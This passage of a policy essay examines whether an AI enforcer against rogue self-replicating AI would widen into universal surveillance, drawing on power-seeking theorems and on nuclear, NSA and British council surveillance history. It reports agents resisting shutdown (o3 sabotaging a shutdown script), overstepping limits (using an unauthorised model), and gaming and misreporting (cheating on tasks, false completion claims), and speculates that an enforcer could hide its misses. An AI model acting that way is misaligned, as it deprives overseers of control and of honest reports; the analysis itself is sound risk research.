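In a small example from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), an agent can enter one of two rooms or a shutdown state, which it can never leave. The left room contains one state where the agent can stay forever and the right room contains two, so with shutdown there are four places to stay. Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and the rewards are shuffled among the states at random. Shutdown is the best place to stay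 in about one shuffle in four. The agent can also alternate between two states in the left room, which is sometimes better than staying in any of the four. The paper proves that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the shuffles. In a game with a million places to stay, such as Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once.

Turner and colleagues prove that perfectly optimal agents, in finite worlds they can fully observe, tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. No real AI system is perfectly optimal or operates in such a world. The claim that these agents would also gather resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

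In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the general claim supports much alarm. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks what it would choose. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or a series of choices, he finds three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

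Gallow's example of Russian roulette shows why more choices do not mean more safety. Sia can take a safe option and end the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her but gives her the same choice again if she survives. If she commits to a complete plan in advance and is equally likely to pick any plan, she will probably pull the trigger, because many more plans begin that way. Gallow concludes that the thesis has "grains of truth" but is mostly false.

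Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together: that power may help with many goals, that agents may therefore pursue some power, and that they may pursue so much that they permanently disempower humanity. He writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

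He also has a clever objection to the theorems. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, like counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would behave this way, engineers have an easy solution to the shutdown problem. If they would not, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, then we can also learn little about how real agents treat shutdown by counting states.

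These objections weaken the argument about enforcers less than they weaken the general one. People would write an enforcer's goal rather than select its desires at random, and the six steps require only that goal and the fact that each power reduces escapes. But Thorstad's bank example applies directly, because an enforcer that also valued the rule of law would stop at the second or third step, however useful the next one was. So the argument depends on whether designers can give an enforcer such values and rely on them to hold under pressure.

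Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this because language models already understand a lot about what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused with sensible reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the moral problem, but an answer to a hypothetical question is a poor predictor of what an agent will do in a long and difficult task.

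The claim that an enforcer would resist changes to its mandate is also disputed. Gallow finds some support for it, since Sia tends to keep her desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it still has. Even if they are right, an enforcer might resist for other reasons, such as an explicit instruction to protect its mandate. The night watchman on Earth would have such an instruction, since its duties include preventing anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims except through agreed procedures.

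Tarsney (2025) proves in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that power helps with most goals in several precise senses, but that no such measure can rank every pair of options. An agent that is satisfied with most outcomes wants protection against the few worst ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make the few best ones more likely. Which of two options gives an agent more useful power can therefore depend on which kind of agent it is. This ambiguity largely disappears for an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if you can bring about nearly any outcome.

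Tarsney's result implies that the enforcer's strength matters. A monitor at one cloud company, surrounded by rivals and regulators, has little chance of gaining absolute power and could lose a lot by trying. Forethought's nightwatchman would have nearly absolute power from the first day, so it would not have to seize any, but it would have a strong reason to keep it.

### How current agents overstep

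Real agents do exceed their instructions. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model maths problems to work through and told it to let a script shut it down. In 7 of 100 runs, the model interfered with the script and kept working.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes more recent cases from METR's study of four AI companies. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when METR made it hard enough. In another test, METR told the same model to use GPT-3.5 through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. Opus noted that the scorer checked only the answers, then used a different model that somebody was offering free online. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the previous model.

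In all these cases the agent was apparently trying to finish its task or to look as if it had. The same seems true of most agents that attacked Hugging Face. The companies also report much less cheating in ordinary use, because it becomes common only when tasks are very hard or impossible. So this is good evidence that agents ignore limits that get in their way, but not that they seek lasting power or would widen a policing mandate.

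Current agents are also bad at the planning needed to widen a mandate. In one test, Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of four runs. METR found that agents are much better at tasks where they can try something, quickly see whether it worked and try again. Taking control of a country's computers offers few chances to do that.

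These results still suggest caution in writing an enforcer's goal. Impossible tasks produce the most cheating, and ensuring that no replicator ever escapes is an impossible task. An enforcer could cheat without taking control, by hiding its misses, relabeling escapes as harmless software or changing how it counts them. On present evidence, this seems more likely than the enforcer taking control, and people would be under surveillance while replicators still escaped.

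### Widening on orders

An enforcer that follows its instructions perfectly can still come to control most of what people do if the people in charge tell it to. The data it collects would already be available for other uses, as with the recordings from Bostrom's freedom tags. In the cost model, using that data to search for tax evaders, for example, adds a benefit for the government, while most of the cost falls on other people.

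AI also removes an obstacle to such orders. A human police force needs thousands of officers, and some of them will refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that a few company executives or officials could gain exclusive access to advanced AI, and that a leading project could run millions of superintelligent systems at once. If AI systems like these did the enforcing and obeyed without question, those few people would not need anyone else's consent.

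The danger could come from a company as well as a state. Planned Obsolescence warns that if the police and the army depended on one company's AI, and the company had trained it to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be relying on double agents. The post suggests requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead, to have internal controls against secret changes, and to sell any model they use themselves. An AI that obeyed the law would give some protection against a rogue executive, but it would not protect against a legislature that voted to widen the enforcer's powers.

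It is hard to protect against both kinds of widening because the obvious safeguards pull in opposite directions.

| How easily people can change the mandate | If the AI widens its own powers | If people order it to widen them |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | People can correct it | Whoever is in charge can expand it |
| With great difficulty | Nobody can correct it | The original limits hold |

The proposal for a night watchman on Earth would deliberately make it hard to change the watchman's duties or retire it, by requiring a consensus of the world's major powers. That would stop one government from turning the watchman against its enemies, but one government could also keep it running after all the others had decided it was a mistake.

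The rules could require several independent bodies to agree before the enforcer gains a power, but let any one of them remove a power or shut the enforcer down. However, a replicator's human helpers, or a government that wanted to protect its own replicator, would then need to win over only one of those bodies to disable the enforcer during an outbreak.

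## How earlier prevention regimes widened or stayed narrow

If a duty to prevent something leads by itself to ever wider surveillance, the history of earlier government prevention systems should show it. Several of these systems did widen a great deal, though often for reasons that have little to do with the argument about replicators, and some later shrank.

### Evasion, reuse and public demand

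Critics often call the widening of a surveillance system "function creep". Koops (2021) notes in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications use the term every year, yet nobody had written a paper about the concept. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore disputable, change in a data-processing system's proper purpose. Each step looks like more of the same, but together the steps give the system a different purpose, and people need to debate whether they want that.

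An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that such definitions make creep sound like an exception caused by technology. It argues that algorithmic systems normally operate this way, because people can easily give them new functions and have political reasons to do so.

To test the surveillance argument, it helps to separate three causes of widening:

- **Evasion.** The targets move to places that nobody watches, and the watchers follow them.
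- **Reuse.** An organisation that holds data or powers for one purpose finds another use for them.
- **Public demand.** After an attack or a visible failure, people want more protection.

The argument that stopping rogue replicators requires universal surveillance relies only on evasion. An enforcer that must stop every replicator has to extend its controls to anywhere one could hide, whoever is in charge. Prevention regimes can also widen because governments reuse their powers or the public demands more from them. These causes can be just as dangerous, but they depend on political choices that another government might make differently. American bank surveillance grew through all three, so it is a poor test of any one of them.

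A system can also become more intrusive while its purpose stays the same. Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) describes governments that introduce a power with strict limits, later complain that the limits make it ineffective, and then weaken them. It quotes a Swedish committee that found it "hardly thinkable" to use the surveillance allowed against terrorists on serious crime in general. In October 2023, Sweden let its police use secret surveillance to prevent serious crimes by criminal networks, even without suspicion of a particular crime.

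Gradual change also meets less resistance. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, points out that the law uses social norms to decide what violates privacy, and that people get used to being watched. If everyone is used to doorbell cameras, the next camera seems like less of a violation.

### Nuclear inspectors and the building next door

Nuclear safeguards are the clearest case of a prevention regime that widened because countries evaded it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Originally, each country declared its nuclear material, and inspectors checked that none had gone missing. A country could pass every check while running a separate programme with undeclared material.

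Iraq did roughly that. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 put the IAEA in charge of verifying that Iraq dismantled its nuclear weapons programme. The inspections revealed significant nuclear activities that Iraq had failed to declare (Mayhew 2023). The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* reports that some of this work had gone on at sites the agency was already inspecting, in buildings next to the ones its inspectors visited. It finds some fault with how the agency had applied the rules, but mainly blames the rules themselves.

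The agency and its member states then spent about five years reappraising the system. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* explains that the aim had widened from detecting the diversion of declared material to also detecting undeclared material and activities. According to a history by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the agency could introduce some new measures under its existing powers, but others needed a new legal agreement. That agreement was the Additional Protocol of May 1997.

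Under the protocol, a country must describe every building on its nuclear sites. It must also report its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its manufacture of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can usually visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if already at the site. The blog An Unexpected Error notes that they can also take environmental samples at undeclared sites, and that these samples may reveal traces of uranium or plutonium.

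Inspectors gained access to more places after Iraq hid its programme where they did not look, which fits the surveillance argument well. But the protocol also forbids them to check a country's information "mechanistically or systematically", and away from nuclear sites and mines they generally need a specific question or inconsistency to resolve. Sampling over a wide area needs separate approval from the agency's board. The host country can also restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets.

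Money was another limit. The IAEA says its budget had barely grown in real terms for years, so the review was meant to find savings as well as new powers. Once the agency concludes that a country has no undeclared nuclear material, it can reduce routine inspections there, so wider access has partly replaced frequent checks.

The results are mixed. In 2004, while preparing its first declarations under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. Libya and Syria did not have the protocol in force at the time of their secret nuclear work. Libya pursued a weapons programme until 2003, and Syria had nearly finished an undeclared reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007.

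The protocol is voluntary, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes, so countries can stay out. About 140 have brought it into force. Iran applied it provisionally until February 2021. The countries with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse, which creates the same problem as a replicator that seeks out unwatched machines.

Pressure for wider powers continues. *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), proposes that countries sell nuclear goods only to buyers that accept the protocol. It also suggests stronger powers for inspectors in countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants, and possibly reports on equipment that has both nuclear and ordinary uses. These proposals would extend the system, but they all concern nuclear technology. After decades of pursuing evaders, the inspectors still have no role in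 policing drugs or tax.

Lawyers disagree about how much the mandate grew. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (Arms Control Law, 2014) addresses a debate with a former head safeguards lawyer of the IAEA about whether inspectors could already look for undeclared material under the old agreements. If they could, part of the apparent widening was the agency starting to use authority it already had.

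### America's telephone records

The US National Security Agency once collected records of most Americans' phone calls. They included the phone numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not its content. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) traces how the government came to justify this collection under a narrow law.

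| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Congress lets the FBI seek court orders for records from four kinds of business, such as car rental firms, if specific facts suggest that the person is a foreign agent |
| October 2001 | Section 215 of the Patriot Act extends this to "any tangible things" and drops the need for specific facts |
| Late 2001 | The NSA begins collecting phone records in bulk on the president's authority, without a court order |
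| March 2006 | Congress requires that the records be relevant to an investigation |
| May 2006 | A secret court approves the bulk collection under Section 215 |
| 2012 | The court lets the NSA search automatically for the contacts of every approved number |

The government's case to the court resembled step 3 of the surveillance argument. The government argued that investigators did not know which of billions of calls were the terrorists', so the NSA needed all the records to search later. It concluded that every record was relevant because the method worked only on the whole collection. The board rejected this reading of "relevant" as circular and unlimited, and found that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

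The argument from ignorance was therefore present, but the programme began after the attacks of September 11, not because terrorists had evaded an earlier, smaller system by moving to phones outside it. Public demand for protection better explains the first stage, and reuse better explains much of what followed.

The rules let analysts start a search of the records only from a number that they had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism, and one of 22 officials had to approve it. But analysts could then look at that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If every number has 75 new contacts, the second step reaches 5,625 numbers and the third more than 420,000. The NSA used about 300 starting numbers in 2012. The board estimated that automated searches on that scale would fill a separate database with records involving over 120 million numbers. Analysts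 could search this database without suspecting anyone of terrorism.

The NSA also broke the rules without meaning to. Before the court took over supervision, the NSA had built an "alert list" of numbers of interest, which it compared with incoming phone records, and it kept doing so afterwards. By January 2009 the list contained nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had the required approval. The NSA's director told the court that no single person had fully understood the system. The board found no evidence of bad faith, so this part of the widening happened mainly because people misunderstood complicated software.

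The benefits were small. The intelligence agencies gave the board 12 cases in which the records had contributed to a success. In five, the records had helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no connection to the United States. In the other seven, they had added or confirmed details, most of which the FBI had obtained independently. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Over seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack.

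This finding is only partly relevant to replicators. The FBI could obtain a suspect's phone records by other means within days or weeks, so instant access rarely mattered. A delay of days would matter a great deal against a replicator that doubled every 53 minutes. The danger of relying on untested claims of necessity applies more generally. In 2009 the court let the collection continue despite the violations, partly because the government had repeatedly called it vital.

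Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press in June 2013. President Obama soon limited searches to two steps from a starting number and required a judge to approve that number. In June 2015 the USA Freedom Act ended the programme by banning bulk collection under the law it had relied on. Under a narrower replacement, phone companies kept the records and supplied only those within two steps of a court-approved number.

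Under the narrower system, 14 court orders in 2018 still produced more than 434 million records involving 19 million phone numbers, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020). Over four years, the program's records contributed to 15 intelligence reports. Two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those two led to a new investigation.

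The data were unreliable too. One company supplied wrong numbers, and the NSA's software automatically requested the records of anyone who had been in contact with those numbers. By May 2018 the agency could no longer tell which records were accurate, so it deleted them all. It stopped the collection in early 2019 after weighing the intelligence value against the costs and the problems with the data. Congress let the legal authority lapse in March 2020.

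This was a substantial retreat, and the NSA made the last part of it voluntarily. It had also ended a similar programme for internet records after concluding that it had limited value. An agency with a preventive mission therefore does not always keep every source of information that might help. Costs and a poor record persuaded the NSA to stop, although the threat of terrorism remained.

Expiry dates can help force such a reckoning, but they work slowly. Section 702, a separate law, lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including those exchanged with Americans. It was due to expire on 12 June 2026, and attempts at a temporary extension failed amid bipartisan opposition, according to *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Tucker, 2026). A month later, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers seemed in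 no hurry to restore it.

Their lack of urgency is easier to understand because the collection never stopped. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the secret court approved a one-year certification in March, which lets the agencies continue until 17 March 2027 even though the law has lapsed. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want major reforms first, including a warrant requirement. The expiry date has given the critics some bargaining power but has not yet made anyone's messages safer.

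### British councils and dog fouling

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) set rules for covert investigations so that they would comply with human rights law. According to the official notes to the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*, RIPA let local councils obtain communications data such as phone bills, watch people secretly in public places, and use undercover informants.

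Councils used these powers for some very minor problems. In 2008 Poole council secretly watched a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area, which a tribunal later ruled unlawful. According to a newspaper article quoted in Black (2016), Midlothian council monitored barking dogs, Allerdale gathered evidence about people feeding pigeons, and Lancaster spent 11 days watching two places for dog fouling. The article draws on freedom of information requests by the Liberal Democrats, who found that councils had launched 2,800 surveillance operations, each lasting up to 90 days.

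Newspapers accused councils of misusing anti-terror laws. This was a little unfair, since Parliament passed RIPA before September 11 and had always meant it to cover more than terrorism. The Act let councils use covert surveillance to prevent crime or disorder, even when the offence was not serious. Councils reused this broad power, rather than stored data, to deal with local complaints. They were not following evaders from watched streets to unwatched ones.

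The figures count operations, not the offences those operations solved or prevented, so they are a poor measure of results. Some uses also sound more sensible than others. Slough investigated an illegal puppy farm, and Wolverhampton investigated dangerous toys and sellers who had turned back the mileage on used cars.

Both parties in the 2010 coalition government had promised to curb the councils. A Home Office review followed in January 2011, as the lawyer Ibrahim Hasan recounts. Since November 2012, councils have needed a magistrate's approval for all three techniques. They can watch people covertly only when investigating an offence with a maximum prison sentence of at least six months, or the sale of alcohol or tobacco to children. The official notes on the *Regulation of surveillance* call the six-month rule a "seriousness threshold".

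Khan, a councillor, explained that councils would lose the ability to use surveillance against littering and dog fouling, though he understood the public's concerns. The exception for alcohol and tobacco shows that pressure to keep a power can be sensible. These offences fall below the threshold, but according to Local Government Lawyer, secret observation is important for corroborating that a shop has sold to a child. The limits may also have left a gap, because lawyers had to work out whether councils could still watch people without using RIPA at all, which Hasan discusses in another article. Even so, politicians had promised to limit a popular enforcement power, and they largely did so within about two years.

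### What kept some regimes narrow

Of these three systems, only nuclear safeguards widened mainly because of evasion, and they stayed within one field. The other two widened further beyond their purpose, but both later narrowed. These cases weakly support the claim that prevention inherently leads to control over most of life.

But the sample is small and biased, because researchers are more likely to study scandals than systems that stayed within their original purpose. Economic crises also lead to calls for more government power. Bjørnskov and Rode (2016), in *And Yet It Grows*, describe the earlier evidence on their effects as mixed, with some crises leading to more intervention and others to deregulation. They argue that the response depends on the government's ideology.

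Nuclear inspectors look for a rare substance, so they can ignore nearly everything else in a country. They also do not try to account for every gram. The IAEA's benchmark for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. Enforcers looking for replicators would have a similar advantage if replicators could do serious harm only on large numbers of data-centre chips. If a few gaming cards were enough, enforcers would have to look among machines that millions of people own, much as the NSA looked among everyone's calls.

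Accepting some failures also helps keep a regime narrow. The rules for controlled medicines can stay tolerable because nobody expects them to stop every stolen pill. Smallpox searchers did need to find every case, but their work ended once the disease was eradicated. The search for replicators would have no such endpoint while people still had copies of capable open-weight models on their hard drives, because anyone could start a new outbreak.

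The wording of a legal threshold and who applied it also made a difference. The British threshold is easy to apply because a magistrate can look up the maximum sentence for an offence. The standard "relevant to an investigation" was much easier to stretch, especially in a secret court that heard only the government's side. An enforcer restricted to "software that has copied itself to a machine without the owner's permission" would have a clearer limit than one told to address "threats related to replication".

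### What may differ with AI enforcers

Some of the limits on earlier systems came from the cost of human labour. If an officer who costs $50 an hour needs an hour to review one person's records, reviewing all 340 million Americans once would cost $17 billion. If an AI could do it for a cent per person, the cost would fall to $3.4 million. These prices are illustrative, but they suggest that tight budgets would restrain an AI enforcer much less than they restrained the IAEA.

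Cheap AI labour would also narrow the gap between holding data and using it, because an AI could examine every stored record for several purposes at once. The NSA held phone records on most Americans, but in 2012 its officials approved only about 300 numbers as starting points for searches.

Speed matters because a regime might widen faster than it can be corrected. After Iraq's nuclear programme came to light, governments took six years to agree on new inspection powers, which gave every country time to object. The court that supervised the NSA renewed its orders about every 90 days, yet the NSA violated them with its alert list for more than two years before the judges found out. An AI enforcer that could revise its own search rules might do so thousands of times between two such renewals. It would need some of that freedom to stop fast replicators, since new ways of hiding could appear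 within hours.

The retreat from bulk collection also depended on people inside the system. When newspapers revealed a related programme in December 2005, the phone companies became nervous about handing over records, which led the government to seek a court order. The public learned of the phone records collection only because Snowden leaked it, nearly 12 years after it began. Official oversight was weak for much of that time. The oversight board had no members between January 2008 and August 2012, and its chairman took office about a week before the first story from Snowden's leak appeared. The board later became influential, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

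An AI enforcer might have no staff who could leak its secrets as Snowden did, and if it worked through monitors built into chips, it might not need much help from companies either. But software can keep a complete record of what it searched for and why, and automatically send it to a court or a parliament. Such software could have reported the unapproved numbers on the alert list on the first day, without anyone risking prison. A government that wanted to avoid another Snowden would have little reason to build in this reporting, so legislators would have to insist on it before the system was running.

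## Ways to stop replicators without watching everything

Wide powers are hard to keep within limits, so it makes sense to look for ways to stop replicators without granting such wide powers. People could make machines harder to break into, check what a chip is running without learning anything else about it, give AI agents property they would lose by going rogue, or accept some risk. Each idea weakens at least one step of the argument for universal surveillance, but none eliminates the need for monitoring.

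### Fixing the machines

Better security weakens step 3, the claim that coverage must be nearly complete. A copy that cannot get into a machine cannot run there, even if nobody is monitoring that machine.

Suppose each copy would make five more without enforcers, three by breaking into machines and two by renting them. If security fixes stop half of the break-ins and identity checks at cloud companies stop half of the rentals, R0 falls from 5 to 2.5. Enforcers then have to stop 60% of copies instead of 80%. If they remove 90% of visible copies in time, they need to monitor 67% of machines instead of 89%. If the fixes and checks stopped more than 80% of copies, outbreaks would die out without any enforcers.

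Better security also slows replicators that spend most of their time looking for targets. If each copy needs a day to find a vulnerable machine, a replicator with Opus 4.6's success rate reaches 1,000 copies in 12 days. Securing half the vulnerable machines would double the search time, so reaching 1,000 copies would take about 24 days.

These calculations assume that a fix makes a whole machine safe, but an intruder needs only one unfixed flaw. If a machine has ten exploitable flaws and its owner fixes each with a probability of 90%, the chance that all ten are fixed is only 35%. Partial patching therefore protects far fewer machines than the share of fixed flaws suggests.

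AI has made it far easier to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a test of this skill, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. It adds that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than find them.

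*Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives figures from 2 November that show how much work remains at each of those stages.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside reviewers checked | 6,376 |
| Candidates that they confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
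| Flaws marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the disclosed flaws were marked as fixed. The security company VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which is harsh because nobody had yet checked most of the candidates and maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not heard about. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also counts nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes. A later article, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), puts confirmed patches at 629, or 12% of the disclosed flaws. It is unclear whether maintainers had sped up or Anthropic had changed how it counted.

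Open-source software maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already struggling in the spring. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, they had patched 75 of the first 530 serious flaws that Anthropic disclosed, and some asked the company to slow down. Some reports also don't warrant a fix. VulnCheck notes that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service.

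The strain goes well beyond one company's project. By 13 November, the number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator then had outages, which suggests that hurried patches are breaking systems. An owner who has seen a patch take down a system may wait longer before installing the next one.

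Many of the new flaws are the kind a replicator needs. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that flaws discovered with AI are more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over a network. Fixing these flaws would hinder replicators more than fixing most others. But a replicator with a good model could look for them too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. From January 2027 the company will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before making it public, with more time where a quick fix is impossible, as in some critical infrastructure.

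Defenders are not fixing vulnerabilities as fast as they are being found, but attackers are not necessarily winning. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence of attackers exploiting only two. Developers also have an advantage over attackers because they can scan new programs before releasing them. Software could therefore become much safer within a few years, while old devices that nobody updates, such as cheap TV boxes, remain easy targets.

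Securing the weights of the most capable models would reduce the number of outbreaks that start. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which suggests serious effort but also that those systems had many weaknesses before. Securing weights works only for models that companies keep private, and it helps only until somebody releases an open-weight model of similar ability, which has recently taken less than a year.

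Checking the identity of cloud customers reveals who is renting a machine but not what they do with it. These checks would make renting harder for a replicator with no human helper, although it could still use stolen accounts or decentralised rental markets. All these measures are worth having even if nobody releases a replicator, because they also stop ordinary criminals.

### Checking a chip without reading its work

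Confidential verification targets step 4, which treats watching compute as if it meant reading everything people do on it. The idea is to let enforcers ask one yes-or-no question about a chip's work and learn nothing but the answer. Suppose they want to know whether a chip is running a model from an approved list. A check could work like this:

1. The developer of each approved model puts its weights through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint. Changing a single parameter gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from it.
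2. When a customer loads a model, a protected part of the chip calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The enforcers send the chip a random number, so that it cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The chip compares the fingerprint with the approved list. It then signs the random number and a "yes" or "no" with a secret key stored in its hardware.
5. The enforcers check the signature. They learn whether the model is on the list, but not which model it is, what the customer typed or what the model answered.

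This method requires trusting the chip and its maker. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The machine's owner runs the model and produces a proof that the output came from an approved model, without revealing the input or the weights. Faking a proof is practically impossible, but producing one takes far more computing power than running the model.

Some of the necessary hardware already exists. The H100 feature that encrypts memory, and so can hide a replicator from the hosting company, can also produce signed statements about the software the chip has loaded. A cheaper approach is for a company to scan its customers' requests without keeping them. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This gives customers less assurance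 than a proof would, because they have to trust Anthropic to delete what it scans.

The most detailed recent study of such checks is a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews. It divides the job in two. Verifiers have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and they have to make sure that nobody is hiding other uses. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this:

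- security features inside the chips
- taps on the connections between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, which show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues think a full version of each of the six methods could verify compliance by itself, so a country would have to defeat all six to cheat. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but warn that countries will probably be able to evade the three technical methods until there has been substantial research and investment. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

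The methods closest to being ready, such as interviews and whistleblowing, are poorly suited to replicators. A secret government project needs engineers, and one of them may talk, but a replicator that has broken into a server may have no human accomplices.

The paper also deals with activity on a much larger scale. It covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and deliberately excludes smaller uses to protect privacy. Even 1,000 chips running for two months use about 1.4 million chip-hours, while a replicator can copy itself in one chip-hour. Two other studies from 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are also mainly about agreements between states.

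Scale may be an easier problem to solve than deciding what the chip should check. An approved list would exclude every model that somebody had adjusted at home, so a student would have to register a thesis project before running it. A list of banned models would be less intrusive but nearly useless, because changing one parameter would give a banned model a new fingerprint. A replicator that ran an approved model would pass either test. Enforcers want to know whether a program has copied itself onto a machine without the owner's permission, but the chip cannot determine this because it has no information about who owns the other machine or what that person agreed to.

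An expert who played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips spent months looking for a mechanism that would detect or block only the excessively risky uses of these chips while preserving privacy and freedom for nearly everyone else. The adviser concluded that there was probably no such mechanism for AI in general, and knew of no meaningful precedent in the history of computing.

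Supporters of strict chip controls often compare them to controls on uranium. The adviser thinks the comparison fails because large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity. Inspectors can check that a power station does not divert its uranium without knowing who uses the electricity or what for. An AI chip is a general-purpose tool, so enforcers cannot find out whether somebody is using it dangerously without learning something about the work itself.

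The adviser and the RAND paper disagree less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues do not claim to have a finished mechanism, and they consider only very large projects, where a boundary is easier to draw. The adviser worries about strict control of the world's chip supply but still supports some export controls and know-your-customer rules. One person's failure to find a mechanism does not prove that none exists. But nobody has built one that works for individual chips, so a government could not rely on one against replicators today.

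Even a perfect mechanism would protect privacy only as long as nobody changed what it checks for. After a software update, a system that can check every chip for unapproved models could check for models that a government finds politically inconvenient. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The same rule could apply to changes in what the system checks for.

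### Agents with something to lose

A replicator with no salary, property or fear of prison is hard to threaten. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes giving AI agents something to lose. If this worked, it would weaken the claim in step 1 that nobody can deter a rogue replicator. It would also weaken step 5, because other AI agents would help with enforcement.

They propose a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, sign contracts and go to court. The owner would give a managing AI a secret digital key, and the law would treat anything done with that key as an act of the company. The manager could issue limited keys to other agents, such as a key to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with an agent could use a public registry to check in a fraction of a second that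 its key is genuine and covers the transaction.

An AI needs compute to run and usually needs money to achieve anything. An A-corp that causes harm can lose both in court, so its manager has reason to obey the law and to share its keys only with agents it can rely on, even if it does not care about the law for its own sake. Managers that choose badly will lose their company's money, so careful ones should become more common over time.

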